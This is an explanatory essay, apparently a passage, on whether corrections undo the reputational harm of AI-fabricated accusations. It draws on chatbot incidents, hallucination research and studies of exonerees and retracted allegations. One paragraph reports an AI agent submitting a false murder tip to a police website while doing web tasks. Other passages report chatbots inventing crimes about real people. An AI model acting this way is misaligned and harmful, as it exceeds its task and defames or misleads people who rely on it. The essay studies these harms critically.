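# Whether Corrections Can Repair Reputational Harm from AI-Fabricated Accusations

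## How AI systems come to accuse real people, and what repair would mean

An AI-fabricated accusation is an AI-generated statement or recording that falsely presents a real person as having done something wrong. Chatbots have produced such accusations in answer to ordinary questions about a name, search engines have shown them in AI-written summaries, and people have made them on purpose with software that imitates voices and faces. The obvious remedy is to tell everyone that the accusation was false. How much of the damage this undoes depends on how people treat a claim once they know it is untrue, and on whether they ever find out.

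In 2024, Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had long covered the courts, typed his name and location into Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, to see how it would describe his articles on culture. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reports that Copilot described him as a convicted child abuser who had escaped from a psychiatric hospital and had exploited grieving women as an undertaker. Copilot also gave his full address, his telephone number and, on request, directions to his home, according to heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*. Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but the authorities rejected it because no person had written the claims. Microsoft tried to remove them, but they reportedly came back, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 770*.

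### Two routes to a false accusation

Copilot produced a falsehood without being asked for one. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text that fits them. Sometimes the new text is false but reads as fact, which researchers call a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and asked for an answer only if the model had one. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

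Birthdays follow no pattern, and a name gives no hint of the date. For each person, 364 wrong dates are as plausible as the right one. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on error. They consider a mix of plausible statements, half true and half random errors, and classify each as valid if the model gives it more than a threshold probability. The model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice the error rate of this test. (The exact bound subtracts two terms, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated.) The test must do badly on facts that follow no pattern. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

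Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors survive because most tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting it doesn't know.

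Most people appear rarely in the text used to train AI models, which is a problem for their reputations. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on things that do not exist, cites several earlier studies for the finding that models are more likely to fabricate something about a concept the rarer it is in their training text. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) explains that a model can report Richard Nixon's crimes accurately because so much text describes them, but may produce only a best guess about a little-known name. That guess is written like a real crime report, with made-up quotations from invented articles in reputable newspapers.

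Rarity explains why a model would output something false about Bernklau, but not why the falsehood was about child abuse. The likelier reason for that is his old job. Ibrahim (2026), in *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*, reports that Copilot linked his name to criminal cases he had once covered. Rarity also doesn't fit the case of Marsha Blackburn, since a United States senator is not obscure. Someone asked Google's model Gemma "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", and by her account in Fortune's *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (2025), it produced a false story set in an election campaign, along with links to fake news articles. The model was continuing from a question that already paired her name with the crime.

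How far developers can eliminate the fault depends somewhat on whether "I don't know" counts as an error. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) relays a proof that any computable language model, whatever its design, must depart from the correct answer on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always output "I don't know" would make no errors if admitting ignorance doesn't count as one. The proof therefore doesn't excuse inventing crimes, since a model can decline to answer, as newer models often do. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a test that used a two-stage prompt to try to get the models to describe a nonexistent lawsuit involving a real person. The models almost always rejected the premise, except in the one low-resource language tested (a language with little text to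 train on). This result is encouraging, but it covers one family of models and one kind of question, and it doesn't help people already accused in earlier answers.

The other route requires a person who wants to create a false accusation. For example, someone can feed samples of a voice into a cloning program, type the words, and get a recording in which the target appears to speak them. The recording is a deepfake, meaning AI-made or AI-altered video, audio or image that appears to show a person saying or doing something they did not. Nobody has to state the accusation, because listeners seem to hear the offence for themselves. Unlike Bernklau's complaint, a deepfake case also involves a human author, whom the police can look for and a court can punish.

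### Who receives it

A chatbot's answer first goes to one user in a private chat. Often that user is the accused, as with Bernklau, and nobody else need have seen it. But the accused cannot find out whether anyone else has. Other people may have asked about the same name and received the same story, a different one or none, much as DeepSeek-V3 produced a new birthday each time. There is no fixed text to retract and no public list of readers, though the company that runs the chatbot may hold records of the conversations. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, faced an acute form of this problem when ChatGPT falsely stated that he had killed two of his sons.

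Private AI output can also spread beyond the user. *Lawyer Files ChatGPT’s False Claims in Murder Appeal* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Stephen Aarons, a New Mexico defence lawyer, used ChatGPT while preparing a murder appeal and filed a brief containing fabricated witnesses and false testimony. The state's Supreme Court held him in contempt and fined him $5,000. The fabrications did not accuse a bystander, but they entered a court record because one reader trusted them, and a false accusation could spread the same way.

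AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, can submit false claims without anyone reading them first. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, while performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) names no suspect, and the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them months later, and then found the entry in their records. Correcting the tip took one message because it had a single known recipient.

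False accusations in search summaries are hard to repair. Google shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its list of results, and a false one can reach anyone who looks up the person's name, such as a customer or a future landlord. The search company can change or remove the summary for future readers, but few people who have already read it will search the name again to see whether it has changed.

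A fake recording tends to reach a whole community at once. When one of an American school principal circulated, the people who heard it included those whose opinions mattered to his life and work. Nobody has a list of everyone who received a recording passed from phone to phone, but a correction can go out through a school's or town's mailing lists, meetings and local press. In this respect, the victim of a deepfake may be better placed than someone whose accusers are scattered strangers searching online.

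### Correction, retraction, notification, redress

A correction is any later message that tells people an earlier claim was false. A retraction is a correction by the source that made the claim, so a newspaper's apology for its own story is a retraction but a rival's fact check is not. Notification means sending a correction directly to the people who received the false claim, as Anthropic did with the Philadelphia police. Redress is what the accused person receives for the harm, such as money, an apology, a court finding or an order to stop. Legal routes to redress include defamation law and, in Europe, data protection law. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) discusses rights to have inaccurate personal data rectified or erased, which might extend to demanding that a company delete an entire model.

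An accused person can get redress without a correction. If a company pays a confidential settlement, for example, readers who believed the accusation will go on believing it. A court finding is also redress, but it corrects the accusation only for people who hear of it.

Companies often respond first by removing the false claims, which neither corrects them nor notifies people who have read them. When Microsoft tried to take down the claims about Bernklau, it was protecting future users, but it told earlier readers nothing. Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, after the complaint about the false rape story, but that did not change the copies on other people's computers. Senator Blackburn's office objected in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025) that the model had been downloaded "by more than 200 million people".

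Publishing a correction does not reliably change what chatbots output either. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, and received misinformation both before and after it published articles on them. An accused person may therefore get a clear public correction while a chatbot continues to repeat the accusation to new readers.

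### What might recover

Suppose a correction does arrive and the reader accepts it. Three things could then improve, and they need not improve together.

Repair most directly concerns whether readers still believe the accused did it. It also concerns their general impression of the accused, such as whether the person seems honest, likeable, or safe to leave children with. A reader may sincerely agree that the story was false and still feel a faint unease without knowing why. Finally, repair concerns how people treat the accused: whether an employer hires them, a landlord lets them a flat, customers keep coming, and strangers leave them in peace. Treatment can stay bad after belief has fully recovered, since an employer who knows the truth may still fear what clients think. It can also recover first, if a tribunal orders an employer to give someone their job back. Safety may depend on a single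 person who never accepts the correction, which matters when the accusation included a home address.

A simple piece of accounting keeps the practical and the psychological parts of the problem together. If a correction reaches a share r of those who saw the accusation, and removes a share e of its effect on them, then it repairs

r × e

of the harm. As an illustration, with numbers that come from no study, let a correction reach one in five of the people who saw the accusation (r = 0.2) and remove half of its effect on each (e = 0.5). It repairs 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10%, and 90% of the harm remains. Because the two shares multiply, the smaller one sets a ceiling. Even a perfectly persuasive correction could not get past 20% here, so better wording would be the wrong thing to spend money on while four in five readers never see it.

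Belief, impression and treatment each have their own e, and a high e for belief does not mean the other two are also high.

The formula also gives everyone equal weight, although some people matter more to a reputation than others. Suppose 1,001 people hear a fake recording, and one of them is the victim's employer, whose reaction accounts for half the harm. A correction with e = 0.5 that reaches the other thousand repairs a quarter of the harm. A phone call to the employer with the same e repairs just as much, although by headcount its r is about 0.001. Someone with little time or money for corrections should probably start with the call.

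Timing is a worse problem because no value of e captures it. An employer who dismisses someone on Monday and reads the correction on Friday may believe it fully, but someone else may already have the job. Some losses come before any correction and can only be redressed. The sum also leaves out a harm that corrections cause. A public correction usually has to repeat the accusation, which introduces it to people who had never heard it.

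Measuring e takes an experiment with at least three groups. One reads only the accusation, another reads the accusation and then the correction, and a control group never sees the accusation. Researchers measure the remaining harm by comparing the corrected group with the control group. If the control group rates a person's trustworthiness at 7 out of 10 on average, the accusation alone lowers that to 5, and the correction raises it to 6, then e is 0.5 and one point of harm remains. Without the control group, the experiment could show that corrections help, but not how much harm they leave. Since studies use different scales, researchers often report an effect size, d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are). A d of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the standard deviation in this invented example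 were two points, the remaining harm would be d = 0.5.

Records of real AI incidents supply almost none of these figures. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) classified the publicly reported responses in 6,893 incident entries, including investigations, lawsuits, compensation and outright denial. They state that their categories do not establish whether any response reduced harm. Evidence on e has to come mostly from experiments, and evidence on how others treat a cleared person from people who were falsely accused long before chatbots existed.

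## People cleared after wrongful convictions

When a court clears a prisoner because he did not commit the crime, the legal system retracts its own accusation. That retraction carries more authority than anything a technology company could publish about its chatbot, so if any correction can fully restore a reputation, an exoneration should. By 2024, the National Registry of Exonerations had recorded more than 3,600 exonerations in the United States since 1989 (Hamilton, Kukucka and colleagues, 2024, *What's in a Name?*). Psychologists have studied how other people see and treat exonerees, who were convicted of a crime and later officially cleared.

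Kirk Bloodsworth left prison in 1993 after nearly nine years, when DNA testing showed that he had not raped and killed a nine-year-old girl. Someone later wrote "child killer" in the dirt on his truck, according to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society. *Perceptions of Exonerees*, a research review by Faison and Smalarz, quotes his story of a woman in a supermarket who grabbed her daughter and told her not to go near him, after which he left his shopping and walked out.

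Not every exoneree describes a life like this. In *Evil is Real and Attitude is Everything*, a study of how wrongful conviction changed people's view of the world, only six participants (10.7%) named stigma as a negative consequence, and eight said there had been no negative consequences. Interviews also lack a control group, which experiments can provide.

### How much doubt survives

In *After Innocence*, Clow and Leach (2015) randomly assigned 86 Canadian students to answer questions about the wrongfully convicted, actual offenders or people in general. This is close to the three-group design described earlier, except that offenders take the place of people whose accusation hasn't been corrected. According to Faison and Smalarz, the students rated the wrongfully convicted as less warm, friendly and respectable than people in general, and about the same as offenders on those traits. They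 rated the wrongfully convicted as more sincere and less violent than offenders. For warmth, e (the share of the accusation's effect that a correction removes) looks close to zero. But with fewer than thirty students per group on average, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between exonerees and offenders.

In an earlier experiment by Thompson and colleagues, also in the review, students read a newspaper article about a paroled offender, an exoneree or someone with no conviction. They rated the exoneree as less good-natured, warm, intelligent and confident than the person with no conviction, but above the offender on all four traits and on honesty. Most later laboratory work fits this middle position better than it fits Clow and Leach's near-tie.

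Hamilton and colleagues asked directly about belief in guilt. They showed 188 American adults an invented tweet from a local television station about Michael Williams, aged 38, who had just left an Illinois prison after nine years. Each version of the tweet described him as wrongly convicted, exonerated, innocent or simply released. On average, participants who saw any of the first three labels put the chance that he had committed the crime at 14% and the chance that he was somehow involved at 19%. They put the chance that he had committed other crimes before at 25%, and the chance that he would commit one in future at 18%.

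With no label, average answers to the questions about his criminality ranged from 41% to 62%, and only the average for future crimes was below 50%. If zero counts as full recovery, the labels therefore removed between 70% and 80% of the belief that he was guilty of the crime itself, but only about 56% of the belief that he would commit future crimes. Zero is too strict a standard for future crimes, since people would presumably give any stranger some small chance of breaking the law. Hamilton and colleagues included no version about a man who had never been to prison, so the true baseline is unknown.

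Answers also varied considerably around the 14% average, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. Since nobody could answer below zero, most participants must have been fairly sure he was innocent, while a minority gave much higher figures.

### Employers and landlords

People may stigmatise exonerees without admitting it or knowing it. Blandisi, Clow and Ricciardelli interviewed thirty Canadian students. All of them believed that the public stigmatises exonerees, but only eight directly reported negative views of their own. Several research teams have therefore studied people's decisions rather than their stated views.

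In *Do exonerees face employment discrimination similar to actual offenders?*, Kukucka, Applegarth and Mello (2020) gave 82 experienced hiring professionals a job application that was identical except that the applicant was an offender, an exoneree or a man with no criminal record. Faison and Smalarz report that the professionals thought the exoneree less articulate, intelligent, competent and trustworthy than the man with no record. The professionals also wanted to contact more of the exoneree's references and offered him a slightly lower wage. The request for more references could be fair caution or polite distrust, and the applicant would have no way to tell which.

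Kimberley Clow then sent a thousand inquiries to the contacts in real Canadian job advertisements. Some mentioned no criminal record, some a conviction for manslaughter, and some a conviction for manslaughter that DNA evidence had overturned. Employers replied less often to inquiries that mentioned either kind of conviction than to those that mentioned no record, and the DNA evidence made no difference. Inquiries that mentioned four years out of work but no conviction drew more replies than either conviction group, so the gap in employment does not explain the result.

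Landlords reacted in much the same way. For *The Effects of Race and Criminal History on Landlords' (Un)willingness to Rent* (2020), Zannella, Clow and colleagues answered online advertisements for flats, first across Canada and then in Toronto. The inquiries in the first study differed only in the sender's criminal history and race, and those in the second only in his criminal history and type of offence. *You Are Not the Tenant I Am Looking For* (Hamovitch, Zannella and colleagues, 2022) gives the wording for the Canada-wide study. The released offender wrote that he had done "something stupid", served his time and finished parole. The exoneree wrote that he had a criminal record but had not committed the crime, and that DNA had exonerated him.

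That study used 1,107 inquiries, 369 for each criminal history. The man with no record received 270 replies (73%), the offender 167 (45%) and the exoneree 117 (32%). (The printed totals swap the offender and exoneree figures, but the counts for each race and most of the percentages fit the order given here.) Zannella and colleagues report the gap as an odds ratio, where the odds are the number of inquiries that got a reply divided by the number that didn't. The odds were 270/99 = 2.7 for the man with no record and 284/454 = 0.63 for the other two together. The first is a little over four times the second (the published ratio is 4.32, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.28 to 5.69). In Toronto the odds ratio was 7.88 for getting a reply and 21.53 for being told that the flat was available, though the interval around the second figure runs from 7 to 66, so its size is very uncertain.

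Landlords who replied were also less likely to offer a viewing to the exoneree (20%) than to the man with no record (36%). Across all inquiries, including those that got no reply, about 27% of those from the man with no record led to an offer, compared with 6% of the exoneree's. Some landlords promised to get back to the applicant later, but none did.

On these counts the exoneree did worse than the man who admitted the crime, perhaps because their messages differed in tone. The offender accepted blame and described a finished punishment, while the exoneree asked a stranger to take his word about a laboratory test. When Kukucka and other colleagues wrote to more than 1,200 landlords in the United States, the two men fared about equally, and both received fewer replies than a man who mentioned no conviction. *Examining the effect of prison time on landlords' willingness to rent* (2023) reports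 two more experiments in the Toronto area. They found discrimination against exonerees both when the applicant mentioned no formal exoneration and when he explained that DNA had cleared him.

All these landlords and employers heard the accusation and the correction in the same sentence, from the accused himself, and could verify neither. Those conditions make it hard for a correction to work, but they are quite realistic for anyone deciding whether to warn a future landlord about what a search engine might show.

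Wiltsie's results look more hopeful. *Impact of exoneration status, race, and criminal history on hiring decisions*, a doctoral dissertation with 422 participants, found that people were more likely to hire a DNA exoneree than a released offender, and more confident in doing so. They also preferred the exoneree to an applicant who had taken an Alford plea, in which a defendant accepts a conviction while maintaining innocence. Exoneration therefore appears to help applicants, at least in hypothetical hiring decisions. But all three applicants had once been convicted, so the comparison lacked a control group of people with no conviction.

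An old accusation can also make a new one more believable. In *Wrongful conviction disadvantages exonerees in subsequent criminal trials* (2026), 120 laypeople acted as jurors in an invented trial where the defendant was a parolee, an exoneree or someone with no previous convictions. The jurors were most willing to convict the parolee, followed by the exoneree and then the person with no previous convictions. This bias held across various measured differences between the jurors. Someone falsely accused by an AI system might face a similar bias if a second rumour appears, though the experiment didn't include defendants who had previously been accused but not convicted.

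### The unexpected result on race

Black people make up about half of American exonerees. In *The Stigma of Wrongful Conviction Differs for White and Black Exonerees*, Faison, Smalarz and colleagues (2023) expected Black exonerees to face more stigma than white ones. In the first experiment, non-Black participants came to a laboratory to meet a new member of the community, a man who did not actually exist. The researchers had told them he was either a businessman or an exoneree, and led them to believe he was Black or white. The experimenter then left each participant alone in a hallway, free to go if the man seemed unlikely to appear. The researchers measured how long each participant waited.

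Participants waited less time for the white exoneree than for the white businessman (d = −0.31) and longer for the Black exoneree than for the Black businessman (d = 0.44). The first difference is uncertain because its confidence interval (−0.72 to 0.10) includes zero. Two further experiments, which used ratings instead of waiting times, showed the same pattern.

Faison and colleagues considered two explanations for why participants reacted more warmly to the Black exoneree. Participants might have wanted to look unprejudiced, or they might have believed that the legal system had treated him more unfairly. The second explanation had clear support in both later experiments. People who read about the Black exoneree believed he had faced more bias, and this belief statistically accounted for part of their warmer reaction. The researchers measured the belief but didn't manipulate it, so they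 can't rule out that participants liked the man first and then came to believe he had faced more bias.

This does not mean that Black exonerees have an easier life. In a study by Howard that Faison and Smalarz review, readers judged a Black exoneree who had falsely confessed to be more aggressive than a white one, more likely to commit a crime and less deserving of help. Landlords in the Canada-wide experiment replied less often to Black and Indigenous applicants overall, although the exonerees received similar numbers of replies (40 for the white applicant, 41 for the Black one and 36 for the Indigenous one). The explanation may carry over to other false accusations. People seem to think better of an accused person when they see him as a victim of injustice, and a bare statement that the charge was false may not make them see him that way.

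### Why the stigma lasts

The simplest explanation is that some people don't accept the correction. Even when a man is described as "exonerated", they may suspect that he was guilty and got off on a technicality. Bloodsworth told interviewers that people in his community thought exonerees had "beat the system". Scherr, Normile and Putney gave 253 people a news story about a man cleared by DNA evidence. Readers doubted his innocence more if he had falsely confessed than if an eyewitness had misidentified him, and those who doubted it were less willing to support counselling or job training for him. Savage and colleagues found that readers blamed the police more for a false confession when the police had used deceptive methods, but were still angrier at an exoneree who had confessed than at one whom a witness had misidentified.

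Most people falsely accused by an AI hallucination have done nothing that looks like a confession, so they should not face this extra penalty. Victims of a deepfake may face it, because the recording seems to show them incriminating themselves.

Doubt about innocence can't fully explain why people avoid exonerees. In a second experiment by Clow and Leach, 125 students read about an exoneree or a person with no conviction, and only three thought the exoneree guilty. People can evidently believe that someone is innocent and still not want him nearby. One proposed reason is stigma by association, in which an exoneree takes on some of the bad reputation of the criminals he lived among for years. A related idea is that prison has changed him, whatever he was like before. One person whom Blandisi and colleagues interviewed was uncomfortable about socialising with an exoneree because of "the people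 he met" in jail.

The worry that prison damaged an exoneree has some basis. Clinical assessments of exonerees describe lasting personality changes after imprisonment, including mistrust and withdrawal. A correction about the crime cannot address this worry, because someone can be innocent and still have been damaged by prison.

If contact with prison causes the stigma, more time in prison should increase it. The 2023 Toronto experiments tested this by telling landlords that the applicant had spent either five or 25 years in prison, and landlords treated the two alike. This is evidence against the idea that stigma grows with time in prison, but it isn't conclusive, because five years may already be enough to put a landlord off. Faison and Smalarz point out that a better test would include an exoneree who spent little or no time in prison.

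Other explanations apply to accusations of any kind. People tend to explain what happens to others by their character, so on hearing of a conviction they may infer that the man is dishonest or violent. When they learn that the conviction was wrong, they may stop believing he committed the crime but still think badly of his character. Psychologists call this belief perseverance. It is closely related to the continued influence effect, in which a claim goes on affecting people's judgements after they have been told it is false. Another theory is that people want to believe the world is just, and protect that belief by deciding that victims must have deserved what happened to them. Smalarz and colleagues looked for evidence that people judge exonerees this way and found none.

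If the damage to exonerees' reputations comes mostly from having been in prison, people targeted by AI-fabricated accusations have less to fear than exonerees do, but if it comes from inferences about character that remain after someone is cleared, they face the same problem.

### Labels, proof, apology and money

The choice of label seems to matter little. Hamilton and colleagues had expected "innocent" to work better than "wrongly convicted", but participants judged Williams about equally under all three labels. The labels also made no difference to American landlords. A small gap appeared only when the same people rated all the labels side by side. These participants gave someone described as "exonerated" a 17.5% chance of having committed the crime, against 12.6% for "wrongly convicted" and 10.2% for "innocent". A correction might as well use "innocent", though the word will probably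 make little difference.

Stronger proof of innocence may not improve how people rate an exoneree. Members of the public in Florida told Thompson they were more confident in an exoneree's innocence when DNA had cleared him. But when 142 of them each read about a single exoneree, they rated him no better if he had been cleared by DNA than by other evidence. In a follow-up, it also made no difference whether he had been acquitted, been pardoned or had his case dismissed. The readers never compared different kinds of proof, and perhaps someone who sees only one case registers only that the man was cleared.

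Faison and Smalarz think evidence that identifies the real culprit might be the most effective proof of innocence. Once people know who committed the crime, they have less reason to go back to suspecting the person who was cleared. Such evidence identified the culprit in 162 of the 367 DNA exonerations that the Innocence Project had counted, but none of the studies Faison and Smalarz review tested its effect on reputation. Some AI cases offer a rough equivalent. Police may find the person who made a deepfake, and a court reporter such as Martin Bernklau can point out that the crimes attributed to him were those of defendants he wrote about. Many hallucinations, though, describe crimes that never happened, so there is no culprit to identify.

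The evidence for apologies is better, though somewhat inconsistent. In Alyx Ivany's master's thesis (2014), 283 Canadian students read about an exoneree who had been convicted of murdering a child. Depending on the version, he received an apology from the Attorney General, financial compensation, both, or neither. The apology made students more sympathetic and more willing to support assistance for him. Compensation made them less willing, perhaps because they thought he had already received what he was owed. In Ivany's second study, an apology helped only an exoneree who had falsely confessed, raising his ratings to the level of those for a man whom a witness had misidentified.

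The mock-juror research of 2026 tested apology and compensation together. In its second experiment, with 378 participants, jurors showed less bias against an exoneree who had received both. They also judged his character less negatively and believed more strongly that he had suffered an injustice, which fits the explanation that Faison and colleagues gave for their results on race. Because the exoneree always received both or neither, the effects of apology and compensation can't be separated, but Ivany's first study suggests that the apology was probably responsible.

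Compensation can also affect whether exonerees feel that the state accepts their innocence. A Canadian whom Campbell and Denov interviewed took the government's refusal to pay him as a sign that it still thought him guilty. Olson, Henderson and colleagues (2023) report in *A Day Late and a Dollar Short* that 43% of American exonerees receive nothing from the state. Yet participants who read that Williams was wrongly convicted, exonerated or innocent thought he should receive about $550,000 in public money on average. This contrasts with the treatment of exonerees who want to rent a flat, although the participants were ordinary Americans, not landlords.

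Teaching people how such errors happen may also help. Ricciardelli and Clow surveyed 354 students before and after a guest lecture on either wrongful convictions or Aboriginal issues. Only the lecture on wrongful convictions improved attitudes towards exonerees. But a lecture only reaches people who have time to attend, and the students rated exonerees as a group rather than a particular person they had once believed guilty. Still, the result suggests that it could be useful for a correction to explain how the falsehood arose as well as deny it.

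### Accused but never convicted

Unlike exonerees, most people whom an AI system falsely accuses have not been found guilty by a jury or sent to prison. A chatbot's output also carries less authority than a verdict. If the accusation is a pure hallucination, there may be no victim, investigation or court file, so a reader who checks should find nothing. But no judge declares the accused person innocent, and often the only correction comes from the accused, which is the kind that worked so poorly with landlords.

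Hoyle, Speechley and Burnett (2016), in *The Impact of Being Wrongly Accused of Abuse in Occupations of Trust*, studied people much closer to this position. They analysed 30 accounts, mainly from teachers and others in education in the UK, and most of the allegations were of sexual abuse of children. Fourteen of the accused had never been charged, 15 had been acquitted, and one had had a conviction quashed. All were innocent in law, though Hoyle and colleagues accept that nobody can prove each of them innocent in fact.

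Hoyle and colleagues write that the accusations "wrecked" participants' lives. Most of those who had been working at the time lost their jobs or could never again work with children or vulnerable adults, partly because background checks can exclude people who have come under suspicion even without a finding of guilt. Participants still felt the stigma long after they were legally cleared, and many described severe depression and anxiety. The lack of any apology was a constant theme.

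So accusations can do serious harm without imprisonment, which removes one reason for thinking that the exoneree research has no bearing on AI. But the study by Hoyle and colleagues can't show how well a correction works, partly because its participants hardly received one. A decision not to charge is not a declaration of innocence, and an acquittal means only that the prosecution failed to prove its case. Many of the losses also came before the accused were cleared, when employers acted on the allegations. The study had no comparison group, and it found many participants through FACT, an organisation that supports people wrongly accused of abuse at work, so it probably drew on those with the worst experiences. The type of accusation also matters, since Hoyle and colleagues believe that people accused but not convicted of most other crimes do not tend to lose their jobs.

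In their 2017 journal article on the same project, Burnett, Hoyle and Speechley explain that courts in England and Wales may admit evidence of a defendant's bad character, including an offence of which an earlier jury acquitted him or for which he was never prosecuted. An accusation that an AI hallucinated, with no complainant, shouldn't count as evidence. But an employer who runs an informal search on a candidate has no rules of evidence to follow and doesn't have to give the candidate a chance to reply.

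Some of the thirty said that when they made new friends or started a relationship, they could not know who had already heard about the allegation. Mentioning it risked making the other person suspicious for the first time, but if they kept quiet, they feared that the person would find out. People accused by a chatbot will recognise this problem.

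## Experiments on retracted allegations about a person

Exonerees have spent years in prison, and many of the people Hoyle and colleagues studied lost their careers before they were cleared, so it is hard to tell how much of the lasting damage comes from the accusation itself. Psychologists can isolate the accusation's effect by inventing a person, accusing him of something, retracting the accusation, and asking readers what they think of him. Their results are mixed, which is surprising because similar experiments about fires and accidents regularly show that a retracted claim still has some influence on readers.

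Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, describe a typical experiment about an event. Participants read a news report about a waterworks that has shut down because of many dead fish in the water. The report blames a company for dumping toxic chemicals, but later retracts the claim, stating that there was no evidence against the company and that it had complied with all standards. When participants answer questions about the incident, they still tend to agree that the company dumped the chemicals and should take responsibility.

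A retracted claim can still influence people who have read the retraction, which is called the continued influence effect. Retractions do help. In Hey and colleagues' own experiment, agreement with the claim fell on all nine questions after the retraction. But in studies with a control group that never reads the claim, the corrected group's answers rarely return fully to the control group's level.

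### A gap in the story, or a lapse of memory

One explanation is that readers build a mental model of the event and revise it as they read. If a story blames chemicals for killing fish, retracting that claim leaves the deaths unexplained, which readers find uncomfortable. They may prefer a complete but wrong story to a correct but incomplete one. This would explain why a retraction works better when it supplies another cause, such as arson in a story that first blamed a warehouse fire on badly stored chemicals.

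The rival explanation attributes the problem to memory. Readers store both the claim and its retraction, but the claim comes to mind automatically, while recalling the retraction takes effort. Someone who hears the company's name a month later may think of poisoned water without recalling the retraction. The effect is stronger when the claim has become more familiar and when people recollect the retraction poorly, which supports this explanation.

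Both explanations could be right, and Hey and colleagues tried to separate them. Their 435 participants read a version of the waterworks story in which the claim and the retraction each came from either a credible journalist or a blogger with little credibility. Half learned the source of each statement just before reading it, and the other half only afterwards. Those who knew in advance held on to the claim more when a journalist had made it, and gave it up more readily when a journalist retracted it. The two effects were about equally strong.

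Participants who learned the sources afterwards showed neither effect, although they had the information long before the final questions. If the problem arose only when people searched their memories for an answer, knowing the sources by then should have made some difference. The result favours the mental-model explanation but doesn't settle the matter, because the retractor's credibility also affected the final answers in a way that participants' understanding of the story didn't account for, and the experiment used only one story.

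The researchers also found that participants who did not yet know where the claim came from believed it about as much as those who thought it came from a credible journalist. This is a problem for anyone accused by a machine, because readers may give an unsourced accusation more credit than it deserves, and learning later that the source was poor may not undo that.

An accusation against a person can be retracted without leaving a gap in the story, unlike the claim in the waterworks story. The dead fish still need a cause after the retraction, but nobody needs an explanation of why a man did not hit his girlfriend. If people keep believing retracted claims because of such gaps, an accusation that explains nothing else should be easier to withdraw.

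### A student, and a man called John

Early evidence suggested that a retraction can undo the harm of a false allegation. In Ecker and Rodricks's *Do False Allegations Persist?* (2020), participants read a list of things that an invented university student had done. Most were neutral, such as playing social tennis, but some participants also read that he had slapped his girlfriend during an argument. The researchers later retracted this allegation for some of them. Those participants rated the student's character and predicted his behavior no less favorably than people who had never read the allegation. This held even when his name suggested a cultural background that people stereotypically associate with domestic violence.

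A 2024 follow-up had the same outcome in four experiments, but its participants rated the person repeatedly as the information came in. Repeated rating may draw attention to the latest information, which in this case was the retraction. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, therefore ran three new experiments in which participants rated the person only at the end. Each had about 300 American participants in three groups: accusation only, accusation and retraction, and control.

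Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, supposedly from four of his acquaintances. Nearly all were mundane, such as that John likes to sing in the car. In the accusation groups, the thirteenth statement accused John, depending on the experiment, of having an affair with his best friend's wife, kicking his dog hard in the head, or cutting down his neighbours' beloved chestnut tree because it blocked his view. A later statement fitted the accusation without proving it: John and his wife saw a marriage therapist, took the dog to the vet with a head injury, or now enjoyed an uninterrupted view of the river. For one group, the nineteenth statement, labelled "RETRACTION", denied the accusation outright and gave no reasons.

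Participants then rated John's likeability on a seven-point scale. The affair accusation lowered his rating by 0.74 points, and after the retraction it was still 0.15 points below the control group's, a difference that was not statistically significant. The tree accusation lowered it by 0.69 points, and the retraction fully reversed the drop. The dog accusation lowered it by 1.51 points, and 0.31 points of that drop remained after the retraction, the only statistically significant difference that remained.

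Participants also answered questions that invited them to use the accusation, such as how the dog might have been injured. The retraction was more effective on these questions, removing roughly 90% or more of the accusation's effect in every experiment, though a small but significant effect again remained in the case of the dog.

Mickelberg and colleagues describe the accusations about the affair and the tree as "fully discounted", which slightly overstates the evidence. They tested whether the remaining differences were small enough to neglect and could not show that they were. Pooling the three experiments was also inconclusive. It would be fairer to say that these retractions repaired most, and perhaps all, of the damage.

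### Fictional candidates and real scandals

Lasting harm was much easier to find in two experiments that Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) reported in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*. They invented 27 candidates for the US Senate, the House of Representatives and state governorships. Each had a face, a short biography and a scandal based on a false accusation against a real politician. The scandals included bribery, racism, sexual harassment and paedophilia.

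Participants first read the biographies and rated how much they liked each candidate, from 0 to 100. They then saw two mock social media posts about each one. For a third of the candidates, the first post made the accusation and the second refuted it. For another third, a neutral post followed the accusation, and for the rest both posts were neutral. Different participants saw different candidates accused, so the results couldn't be due to a particular candidate's face or biography. Few real victims get a correction as good as these refutations, each of which appeared to come from a reputable news organisation with a blue tick beside its name and explained that the accusation came from a misunderstanding or a deliberate fabrication.

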